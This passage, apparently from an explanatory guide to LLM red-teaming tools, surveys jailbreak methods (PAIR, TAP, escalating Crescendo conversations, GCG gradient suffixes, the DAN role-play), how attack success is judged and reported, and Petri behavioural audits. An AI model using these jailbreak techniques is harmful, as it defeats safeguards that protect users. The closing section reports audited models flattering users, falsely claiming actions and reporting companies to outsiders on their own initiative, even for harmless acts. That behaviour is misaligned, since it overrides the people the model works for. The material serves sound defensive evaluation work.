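PAIR gives the attacker model a goal and asks it for a prompt. The target model replies and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker gets the prompt, the reply and the score, writes an assessment of how to improve, and tries again. The target receives each prompt as a new conversation, so it has no record of the earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues allowed at most 90 queries per goal and found that many short runs worked better than a few long ones.

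PAIR achieved 88% of the goals against Vicuna-13B, an open model, and 48% against a version of GPT-4. It achieved none against Claude 2.1. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average, while failed ones used all 90 allowed, so the average across all attacks would be about 58.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a method called TAP, for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt instead of one. A second model removes revisions that have drifted from the goal before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. For example, three prompts with four revisions each would make twelve candidates. If five were off topic, the target would receive seven, and the program might keep the best three. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial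 Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, an older technique that keeps only the best few candidates at each step.

Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 40 queries for PAIR in the same test. Mehrotra and colleagues then tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with one part removed at a time. The full version succeeded on 84% of goals, using about 23 queries on average. Limiting it to one revision at a time lowered the success rate to 48%. Removing only the off-topic filter lowered the rate to 72% and raised the average to 55 queries. Exploring several revisions therefore accounts for most of the extra success, while the filter mainly saves queries. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, TAP succeeded on just 4% of goals.

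PAIR and TAP search for a single message that works. *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), describes Crescendo, a method that spreads the attack over a conversation. Crescendo starts with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for slightly more each time, referring back to what the target has just written. Each message can look harmless on its own, so a filter that reads only the user's messages may miss the attack.

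The target's own words seem to matter a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers led Llama-2 70B towards writing a paragraph that used a particular swear word. The estimated chance that the model would comply was 99.9% when the last message only referred back to the word, but below 1% when the message named it. The researchers tested a single mild example and estimated compliance from how the reply was likely to begin, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that all Crescendo attacks depend on it.

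In the automated version, which is part of PyRIT, an attacker model writes each message after reading the target's latest reply. If the target refuses, the software deletes that message from the target's history and tries another. Russinovich and colleagues ran ten conversations per goal, limiting each to ten rounds and ten of these retries. On average, 56% of conversations with GPT-4 succeeded, compared with 40% of PAIR's attempts. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded for 98% of goals, compared with 76% for PAIR.

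All three methods need only black-box access to the target, although Crescendo's retries also require the tester to control the conversation history. Their shared weakness is that they depend on an attacker model, which may refuse to write attacks or stop producing new ones, and a judge model, which may be wrong. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks (2025)* used PyRIT's Crescendo and found that the scoring model's judgments of success sometimes differed from the researchers'.

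### Gradient search on open weights

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The attacker also chooses the opening words of a compliant reply, and the program looks for the suffix that makes this opening most likely:

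minimise over s: −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the request, s is the suffix, y is the chosen opening, and p is the probability the model assigns to y given x and s. The quantity is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.1 when p is 90%.

At each step, the program calculates the gradient to estimate how replacing each token in the suffix would change the result. It then tries a batch of promising replacements and keeps the best. A typical run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The attacker runs the model on their own machines, so no outside company can see or block the queries, but the computing is expensive.

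The suffixes usually look like gibberish, so a filter can catch many of them by measuring perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. The objective also covers only the beginning of the reply, so a model might start by agreeing and then refuse.

To use GCG against a closed model, an attacker has to find a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one, where it often fails. Mehrotra and colleagues tested prompts that had worked on Vicuna against GPT-4. None of the 50 GCG prompts worked, while seven of the 49 TAP prompts did. Both rates are low, but TAP's readable prompts seem to transfer better than GCG's gibberish.

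In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe gradient methods for language models as still unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. Gradients are a good guide for images because a small change to the pixels usually has a small effect. They are harder to use on text because words aren't continuous, and changing one word in a prompt can alter the whole reply.

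Garak can run the GCG search itself or send suffixes found earlier. Sending stored suffixes is much faster, but it has all the problems of a fixed collection. Garak also has a stored version of TAP, so a report that a model resisted TAP should specify which version the tester used.

### Attackers trained for the job

PAIR and TAP use general-purpose models with detailed instructions. A developer can instead train a model specifically to attack, and Garak's atkgen (attack generation) is a small early example of this.

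Derczynski and colleagues started with a public set of conversations in which people had tried to make an AI assistant misbehave. They used a toxicity classifier to pick out the conversations in which the assistant had given a toxic reply. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate the human side of those conversations. Given the assistant's last message, atkgen writes what a human attacker might say next.

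They tested it in conversations of five exchanges. The toxicity rate was 17.0% for GPT-2 itself, 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5. They couldn't get full results from the AI company Cohere because its API rejected the prompts as too toxic.

Atkgen takes little compute to run and needs only black-box access, but it uses only the latest message in the conversation and doesn't learn during a test. Its training data is public, and developers have used the same data to teach models what not to write, so a trained attacker can become outdated, just as a list of prompts can. Derczynski and colleagues propose retraining it on the successful attacks in garak's hit logs.

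Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself. The attacker writes prompts and receives a reward based on the target's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts like the successful ones more likely. Nasr and colleagues used this against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and achieved every goal in their test. They allowed large amounts of computing because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, so their results are weak evidence of what an attacker with little computing could do. More recently, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to act as an attacker.

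### OpenRT's comparison of 37 methods

Researchers usually test a new method on their own choice of models and goals, so success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts 37 published methods, including GPTFuzzer, PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and GCG, into one framework. Like garak and PyRIT, OpenRT is built from replaceable parts. A user lists the target, dataset, attack and judge in a configuration file, and the software runs many attacks at the same time.

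In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported tests on 20 models. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker model wherever a method needed one. A judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success. The success rates below are the share of requests that succeeded. The published results cover 35 methods for the ten models that accept images and 26 for the ten text-only models.

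Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average success rate, at 13.44%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 22.94%. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 72.46%. Wang and colleagues report an overall average of 49.14%, but weighting each model equally in their results tables gives about 48.5%. These models have since been superseded, so the late 2025 rates are not a guide to current models.

The averages also hide wide variation, so a tester who tried only one method could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one it was. Against Grok 4.1 Fast, RedQueen succeeded 1.5% of the time, X-Teaming succeeded 90.5% of the time, and two other methods succeeded every time. CipherChat, which encodes the request, never worked on Gemini 3 Pro Preview but worked 97.5% of the time on DeepSeek-R1.

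An average over methods is a strange measure of security, because attackers don't choose methods at random and adding ten useless attacks to the list would make every model look safer. The strongest method in the test, EvoSynth, succeeded 74% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99% on GPT-5.2. Those figures are closer to what a determined attacker could have achieved, but they need independent checking because several of OpenRT's developers also created EvoSynth.

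Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods now dominate and that static ones are increasingly brittle. Their results support this only as a loose rule. EvoSynth and X-Teaming, which both use several cooperating models, did best overall. But GPTFuzzer and TAP each succeeded on 11% of requests against GPT-5.2. Mousetrap, which hides the request in nested puzzles, succeeded on 97.5% against the same model but on none against Claude Haiku 4.5.

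Using more tokens didn't guarantee more success either. GPTFuzzer used 9.44 million tokens against GPT-5.2. A far simpler method, which puts made-up examples of compliance before the request, used fewer than 200,000 and had a 14% success rate. It makes sense to run the methods that use fewer tokens first.

### Static and adaptive attacks compared

The strongest evidence for adaptive testing comes from defences that had performed very well against static attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Against two defences that help a model keep track of the user's real instructions, static attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

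"Adaptive" has a stronger meaning here than it does for PAIR. PAIR adapts to the target's replies but uses the same procedure against every target, while Nasr and colleagues also chose and tuned their attacks for each defence. *Revisiting JBShield (2026)* cites a case where such tuning was decisive. Two researchers made three changes to an attack that Circuit Breakers' developers had used in their own evaluation, and it then succeeded every time. An off-the-shelf tool needs its user's help to tailor attacks in this way.

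Adaptive attacks stay effective longer than static ones because blocking one prompt doesn't remove the weakness behind it. If a developer trains a model to refuse a particular role-play, a fixed prompt that uses it stops working, but an attacker model can use the new refusal to write a different story, and can keep trying after many failures.

People are still sometimes better than software at finding attacks. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human attackers in all of them, so the software missed attacks that people could find. The human figure is for the participants as a group, drawn from a competition with more than 500 entrants, so it doesn't show that an average person beats the software.

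Adaptation makes the results harder to reproduce. Testers can repeat a fixed test by sending the same prompts again. In an adaptive test, the attacker, the target and the judge may all behave slightly differently the second time, and one different reply can change the rest of the attack. If a company withdraws the model that served as the attacker, nobody can repeat the test exactly.

PAIR's published results vary with the set-up. Chao and colleagues reported a 48% success rate on GPT-4, and Mehrotra and colleagues reported 60%, but they used different attacker models, judges, goals and versions of GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that TAP usually beat PAIR, whereas in OpenRT's tests PAIR beat TAP on 17 of the 20 models. OpenRT used newer targets and different software and settings, so neither result refutes the other, but one paper is not enough to choose between the two methods.

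A saved transcript proves that the failure happened and gives the developer something to fix. Replaying it is less useful because the saved messages are now a static attack, and in a Crescendo conversation they may refer to things that the target didn't write this time. Russinovich and colleagues therefore suggest using the automated attacker as the benchmark instead of a fixed set of conversations. To compare two versions of a chatbot this way, a team should keep the attacker model, its instructions, the judge and the query limit the same, and run the attack several times on each version.

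## How does a tool decide that an attack worked, and what does its success rate mean?

According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, a garak scan often produces tens of thousands of replies. That is too many for people to read, so automatic judges decide which attacks worked. The tool divides the number of successes by the number of attempts, or by the number of goals, to get an attack success rate (ASR). A harmless reply that a judge wrongly counts as a success raises the rate as much as a real success does.

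### Four kinds of judge

The simplest way to judge an attack is a keyword rule, which searches the reply for particular text. One well-known jailbreak tells the model to play a character called DAN and label its answers with that name, so garak's detector looks for the label. Such rules are fast and always give the same result on the same text. They work well when success has a definite form, as when a probe checks whether a software package exists, but badly when the meaning matters. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that took on the character an attack asked for, but garak recorded a failed attack because the reply lacked a colon after the character's name. In a Giskard scan, a model wrote that it was willing to produce unethical content, and a rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal.

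A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wordings that no rule covers. But it is unreliable on text unlike those examples, and attacks produce a lot of such text. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, mention a classifier that marked some replies as harmful although they contained only the special markers a model uses for an unknown word or the end of a text. The researchers who trained the classifier had to filter those replies out.

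A model judge is a language model with written instructions for grading replies. It can take the request and the context into account, but it may misapply its instructions. In one PyRIT test that Brokman and colleagues describe, the attack asked for two answers, a normal one and one without restrictions. The target refused in the first and complied in the second. The judge's explanation mentioned the harmful part, but the judge classed the attack as a failure because the reply contained a refusal. A tester can see what went wrong by reading the explanation, but not from the verdict alone.

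Testers normally measure the other judges against people, but those people have to agree on what they are looking for. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people graded replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a grade of 3 or above counted as harmful. They graded the model's willingness to help, so malware that wouldn't run could still count as harmful, which a security team that only cares about working malware would call a false alarm. The outside labellers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. When the researchers checked 90 of these labellers' assignments, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

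### How often the judges are wrong

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research published the first hands-on comparison of these scanners in late 2024. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 prompts, and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' judges. The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4o. The last column is their estimate of how far the judge's errors could shift the success rate.

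| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Reported ASR | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

All four tools tested the same model, so the differences come from their attacks and their judges. Brokman and colleagues took garak's high success rates as a sign that its attacks were the best, but this inference is weak because garak's own judges produced those rates and had the largest errors in the study. Garak's worst margin of error was 26%, which the researchers equate to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

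The study found PyRIT's model judges the most reliable, but some of the figures behind that ranking look like misprints. PyRIT had only 20 multi-turn attacks, so a single wrong verdict would be an error of 5%, yet the study gives margins of error of 0.1% and 0.2% for two of the models. All four tools have changed a great deal since, so the exact numbers are out of date. The study's main proposal, that a scanner shouldn't be described as covering a vulnerability if its judge can't recognise it reliably, still makes sense.

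Garak's developers have since begun to grade their own detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they run each one on labelled replies and calculate its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures by the target, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. A single score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

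Garak rates a detector excellent if its F1 is above 0.8 and critical if its F1 is 0.2 or lower, with three tiers in between. Some of the labels used to calculate F1 come from language models, so a detector may score well by making the same mistakes as those models. Some detectors have no scores yet.

F1 also depends on how common failures are in the labelled replies. If half the replies are failures, a detector that flags 90% of real failures and 10% of harmless replies has a precision of 90% and an excellent F1 of 0.90. If only one reply in twenty is a failure, the same detector's precision drops to 32% and its F1 to a moderate 0.47. A developer choosing a detector for a chatbot that rarely fails should therefore check how it performs on data in which failures are rare.

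The recent paper *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies that looked harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. They rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four out of five flagged replies in this collection.

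The researchers then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so that guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. The judge supplied with HarmBench was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. Neither changing the cutoff between harmful and harmless nor combining the judges helped much. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

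Judges would probably do better than this on an ordinary scan. The labellers saw only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the collection leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and any harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. The four judges date from 2024, and a leading model from late 2026 may do much better. But the replies that an automatic judge flags are also the ones a scan reports as successes, so a team should check a sample of them before trusting the total.

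### From the true rate to the reported rate

A tester who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can use simple algebra to calculate how those mistakes change the measured success rate. Let a be the share of attacks that really succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

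A reported success can arise in two ways. Either the attack really succeeds and the judge catches it, which happens in a share TPR × a of cases, or the attack fails and the judge counts it anyway, which happens in a share FPR × (1 − a). Adding them gives

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each system and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. The rates in the table below would produce this result.

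| Per 100 attacks | System A (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) | System B (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported successes | 46 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge misses more of the successful attacks on system A and wrongly counts more of the failed attacks on system B as successes, so B looks less safe. The judge's overall accuracy does not show this difference in errors.

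Two judges can disagree about which of two models is more vulnerable to the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two Claude models that other researchers scored with two judges. A rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. If each judge had done better than guessing and had the same error rates on both models, they would have ranked the models in the same order. Unless chance explains the reversal, at least one judge must have had different error rates on the two models.

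Attack methods can differ in the same way. Jailbreaks that add gibberish to a prompt may cause the target model to write nonsense, which some judges count as harmful. Such a judge may rate one of these jailbreaks above another that produces less nonsense and more real harm.

False positives matter most for secure systems, because nearly all attacks on them fail. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the expected ASR would be 30% for a system on which every attack fails and 33% for one on which 5% of attacks succeed. A company that eliminated that last 5% would therefore see the expected ASR fall by only three percentage points.

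### Correcting an observed rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

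To use it, a team needs people to label some replies to estimate the TPR and FPR, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the estimates for system A come from 200 labelled replies, half of them real successes. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59% for the true rate, even if the scan includes an unlimited number of replies. Labelling more replies would narrow that interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small batch first to see whether errors on real successes or on failed attacks add more uncertainty, then focusing most of the remaining labelling on that kind of reply.

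The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If the TPR is only 10 percentage points above the FPR, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can be negative, for example if the observed rate is 20% and the estimated FPR is 30%. Software may round this up to zero, but a clearly negative result suggests that the judge's error rates on the scan differ from those on the labelled replies.

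A judge's TPR and FPR can differ between models, so using one model's rates to correct another's result can make the comparison worse. If the team applied system A's rates to system B, it would get a corrected success rate of (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 73%. The gap between the systems would grow from 14 points to 23, although they are equally vulnerable.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can happen with real data. The judges graded answers to exam questions instead of attacks, but the algebra is the same. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one comparison, reusing a single set of rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before deciding whether to share the rates. These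 measurements require much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

### How many tries count as one attack?

Even a perfect judge leaves room for confusion, because a success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
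| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that changes the settings for how the model chooses its words and leaves the prompt unchanged. They reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for the gradient search GCG. But for their own attack they generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG they used one reply per goal, from the last prompt its search produced.

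The first number is roughly how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while the second is how often a single reply is harmful. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but this comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also score GCG on the best of 392 prompts from its search.

A rerun of the experiment on two Llama 2 models tested whether the settings mattered. For most settings, a single reply was harmful about 20% of the time. The rate of getting at least one harmful reply in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's word choices more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on each try for many prompts, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, and 49 tries are often enough for a small chance to produce a success. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining random replies with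 many tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested an attack that only repeats a plain harmful request. They sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness turned up, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as harmful. The requests came from an earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, in which the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, anyone who publishes a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

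Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and these errors are independent, a model that never complies has a 39% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 50 tries and a 98% chance in 392. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this most affected Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores highest. In one test, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers allowed for false positives, and the lowest afterward. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

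Counting repeated tries is reasonable because real attackers can try again too. How many tries to count depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. If a bank locks an account after three refused requests, the success rate over three tries is the most relevant. If anyone can open new accounts for free, the rate over hundreds of tries is more relevant.

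Garak now reports both kinds of rate. Its ordinary ASR is the share of all replies in which the target fails. A newer measure, hit@k, is the share of prompts for which the target fails in at least one of k replies. Suppose garak sends five prompts five times each and five of the 25 replies are harmful. The ordinary rate is 20%. Hit@5 is 100% if each prompt produced one harmful reply, but 20% if a single prompt produced all five. In the first case, an attacker who keeps trying can succeed with almost any goal, while in the second, the target has one serious weakness that may be easy to fix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, recommends also reporting how the chance of success varies across prompts, because this determines the rate for any number of tries.

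Researchers also use the same name for different calculations. In Yu and colleagues' paper on GPTFuzzer, the "Top-1" rate is the percentage of goals achieved by the single best template. Chu and colleagues use the name for the percentage of goals achieved by at least one attempt. If a tester has ten templates and ten goals, and each template works on only one goal, different from the others, the first calculation gives 10% and the second 100%.

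### Whether the prompts ask for anything harmful

A judge that checks for compliance counts a success whenever the model answers, so every prompt must be a request the model should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but some are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was debatable in the other seven. Several requests asked only whether the model could help with a campaign, not for the campaign material itself. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban, but many of those successes may just be models answering acceptable questions.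 The 83% success rate for plain requests sent 50 times has the same weakness, because that test used the same 160 requests.

Poor prompts also spoil comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a model will probably seem weaker on adult content, more because of how the requests were written than because of the model itself.

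A low success rate can also mislead, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score but is useless. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends including harmless requests to measure how often the model refuses when it shouldn't. For example, a bank might add ordinary questions about fraud to check that its chatbot still tells customers how to recognise a scam.

### Garak's intervals, grades and overall score

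Garak adds several numbers to the raw success rate to help users interpret it. The first is a confidence interval, which it calculates when a probe and detector pair has at least 30 results. It does this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from those results and recording how much the rate changes. Garak's documentation gives the example of a rate of 45.23% with an interval from 40.50% to 50.30%.

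The interval also allows for the detector's errors if garak has measured them. If it hasn't, garak calculates the interval as if the detector were perfect. An untested detector can therefore produce a narrower interval than one with known faults, and the user may take the narrower one as the better result. The 30 results may also come from as few as six prompts.

The second number is a Z-score, which compares the target with a reference set of other models. garak's *Calibration* describes how the developers choose the set. They look for recent models of different sizes, take no more than two from any one provider, and prefer models with published weights because those are the easiest to test. For each probe and detector, garak calculates the average pass rate of these models, meaning the share of attacks they resist, and the standard deviation, which measures how much their pass rates vary.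 Then

Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate) ÷ standard deviation.

If the reference models resist 60% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a target that resists 75% has a Z-score of +1. About two-thirds of models score between −1 and +1.

A target can get a good Z-score and still be unsafe. If the average pass rate is 10% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a target that resists 20% of attacks gets an excellent +2, but four out of five attacks still work. An operator deciding whether to launch a chatbot needs the pass rate, while the Z-score is more useful for deciding whether another model would do better.

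Garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The developers set the boundaries from experience. Users who want one number for the whole scan can run a further program, which garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes. It works as follows:

1. For each probe and detector pair, take the lower of the two grades.
2. Sort the results by the importance of the probe, keeping Tier 1 and Tier 2 and leaving out the rest.
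3. Calculate the harmonic mean of each tier, which gives low grades more influence than an ordinary average would.
4. Average the two tiers, counting Tier 1 twice, and round to one decimal place.

The overall score lies between 1.0 and 5.0. Suppose nineteen Tier 1 results have grade 5, one has grade 1, and every Tier 2 result has grade 5. The harmonic mean for Tier 1 is 20 ÷ (19/5 + 1/1), or about 4.17, and the overall score is (2 × 4.17 + 5) ÷ 3, or 4.4. An ordinary average would give 4.9, so the formula penalises the failure more heavily. But a manager who sees 4.4 out of 5 is unlikely to guess that the chatbot got the worst possible grade on one of the most important tests.

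Garak's developers call it a security risk to rely on the overall score instead of the full report, "without exceptions". Like other garak results, the overall score is comparable only between runs with the same version and configuration, and the program prints a checksum to help users confirm that these match. Newer versions usually give lower scores.

### Is a scan a benchmark?

Garak's creators originally objected to ranking models by their scans. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues wrote that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users can configure each run differently, fixed tests go stale, and what counts as a failure depends on the application. In their view, red teaming should help people explore a system and make better decisions about it, and a table of success rates does not serve that purpose. They also warned that measuring how well the detectors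 work is difficult and may require new labelled replies for every model.

The later scoring system is hard to reconcile with this. A Z-score compares a model's results on a set of attacks with those of other models, as a benchmark does. The restrictions on comparing versions and configurations address differences between runs, and updates to the probes and reference models help keep the test current. But the grade boundaries are still the same for a bank's chatbot as for a novelist's assistant.

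The developers' change of course is understandable. Someone who learns that a probe succeeded 30% of the time will want to know whether that is bad, and a comparison with similar models is a reasonable place to start. The scores are most defensible when a team uses them to track one application over time. They are much weaker evidence that one company's model is safer than another's, because the detectors may make different mistakes on the two models.

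### What a report has to state

One transcript that a person has checked is enough to show that an attack is possible. Comparing two success rates takes far more information, which reports often leave out. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says that the tool's developers regularly can't reproduce published rates without reconstructing missing details, especially the number of tries, the prompts and the judge.

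Before anyone compares two rates, both reports should state:

- **Target:** the exact model and version, its system prompt and filters, the randomness setting and the maximum length of a reply.
- **Goals:** the number and source of the harmful requests, and the policy that an answer would break.
- **Attack:** the method, the attacker's access to the target, the tool's version and settings, and whether the tester tuned the attack on the same requests used to measure it.
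- **Tries:** the number allowed for each goal, and whether the attack stopped at the first success.
- **Calculation:** whether the rate is a share of replies, prompts or goals, whether one prompt had to work for every goal, and how the tester treated replies that the judge couldn't score.
- **Success:** a definition clear enough for two people to apply it to the same reply and usually agree.
- **Judge:** its version, instructions and cutoff, with its TPR and FPR for each target and attack and the number of human labels behind them.
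- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval that covers both the limited number of attacks and the judge's errors.

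## What can the tools reveal about a model's behaviour and hidden workings?

An attack success rate measures how often attacks make a model break a rule, but many failures happen without an attacker. A model may flatter a user who is about to make a terrible decision, or say it sent an email when it didn't. Behavioural auditing looks for these tendencies by putting the model in many situations and recording what it does. Other tools recover facts that a provider hasn't published, such as a hidden system prompt or the size of a model. If the weights are open, researchers can also examine the model's internal computation.

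### How Petri stages an audit

The best-known open auditing tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published the first comparison, of 14 models from several companies, in which its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least risky, slightly ahead of GPT-5. It has since given the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the handover on 8 May 2026. The handover coincided with the release of Petri 3.0, and Meridian Labs lists updates up to version 3.0.9.

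An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario in ordinary English. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a user at the start of a manic episode who wants help with reckless plans. A language model called the auditor uses the description to write a system prompt for the target model and an opening message, in which the user says they have been awake for two days and want to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. The target replies, the auditor responds with the next message, and the conversation continues for up to 30 turns by default.

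The auditor can also invent software tools for the target to use. If the target asks to read a mailbox, for example, the auditor makes up the emails. Scenarios therefore take very little work to build, since nobody has to write the emails or set up a server. Much of the scenarios' artificiality also comes from these invented tools.

If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch, which the target can no longer see. In the example, the auditor might drop the detail about the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, to test whether the target still expresses concern when the request is milder.

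A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, citing particular messages. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, 38 dimensions are built in. Most concern the target's behaviour, such as whether it flatters the user unprompted, but a few concern the audit itself. One flags audits in which the auditor never set up a valid scenario, and another rates how realistic the scenario looks. Testers should check these audit scores first, because a target can score well simply because it was never properly tested.

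Petri runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluations. An Inspect test has a dataset of samples, a solver that gets a response from the model, and a scorer. In Petri, these are the seeds, the conversation and the judge. Inspect connects to the model providers, runs the samples in parallel and saves every transcript in a log that testers can browse. PyPI, the public Python package index, also lists companion packages for analysing transcripts and running coding agents. A team that already uses Inspect for ordinary capability tests can add a Petri audit without learning a second system.

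Petri's full default set has more than 170 seeds. At 30 turns each, an audit can require over 5,000 replies from the target, plus the auditor's work. Meridian Labs warns that this takes a few hours and costs a significant amount, and suggests starting with a handful of seeds.

Audits can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for with a list of prompts. Anthropic placed models inside fictional companies, gave them routine tasks and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders. They were more likely to do this if the system prompt gave them a lot of independence, and less likely if the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. But some also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following the conventions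 of a story more than weighing harm.

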